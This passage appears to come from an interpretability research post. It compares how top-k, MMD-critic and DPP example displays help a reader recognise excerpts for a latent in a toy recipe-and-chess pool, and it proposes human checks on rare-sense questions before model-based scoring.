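In the toy pool, suppose that a reader recognizes an excerpt if the display includes one of the same kind, and otherwise guesses. If the new excerpts are half recipes and half chess, a reader shown the top-3 display scores 75%, because they have to guess about chess. A reader scores 100% with MMD-critic's two recipes and one chess excerpt, and also with the recipe, chess excerpt and timetable that an equal-quality DPP picks. The timetable doesn't raise the score, since an outlier by definition doesn't help anyone predict other inputs.

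A display that confused its readers, as the varied food examples confused Llama, would score lower. The agreement between people and language models might not carry over to this version, though, because Paulo and Belrose measured it on whole latents, not rare senses. It would be worth having people judge a few hundred rare-sense questions before leaving the rest to a model.
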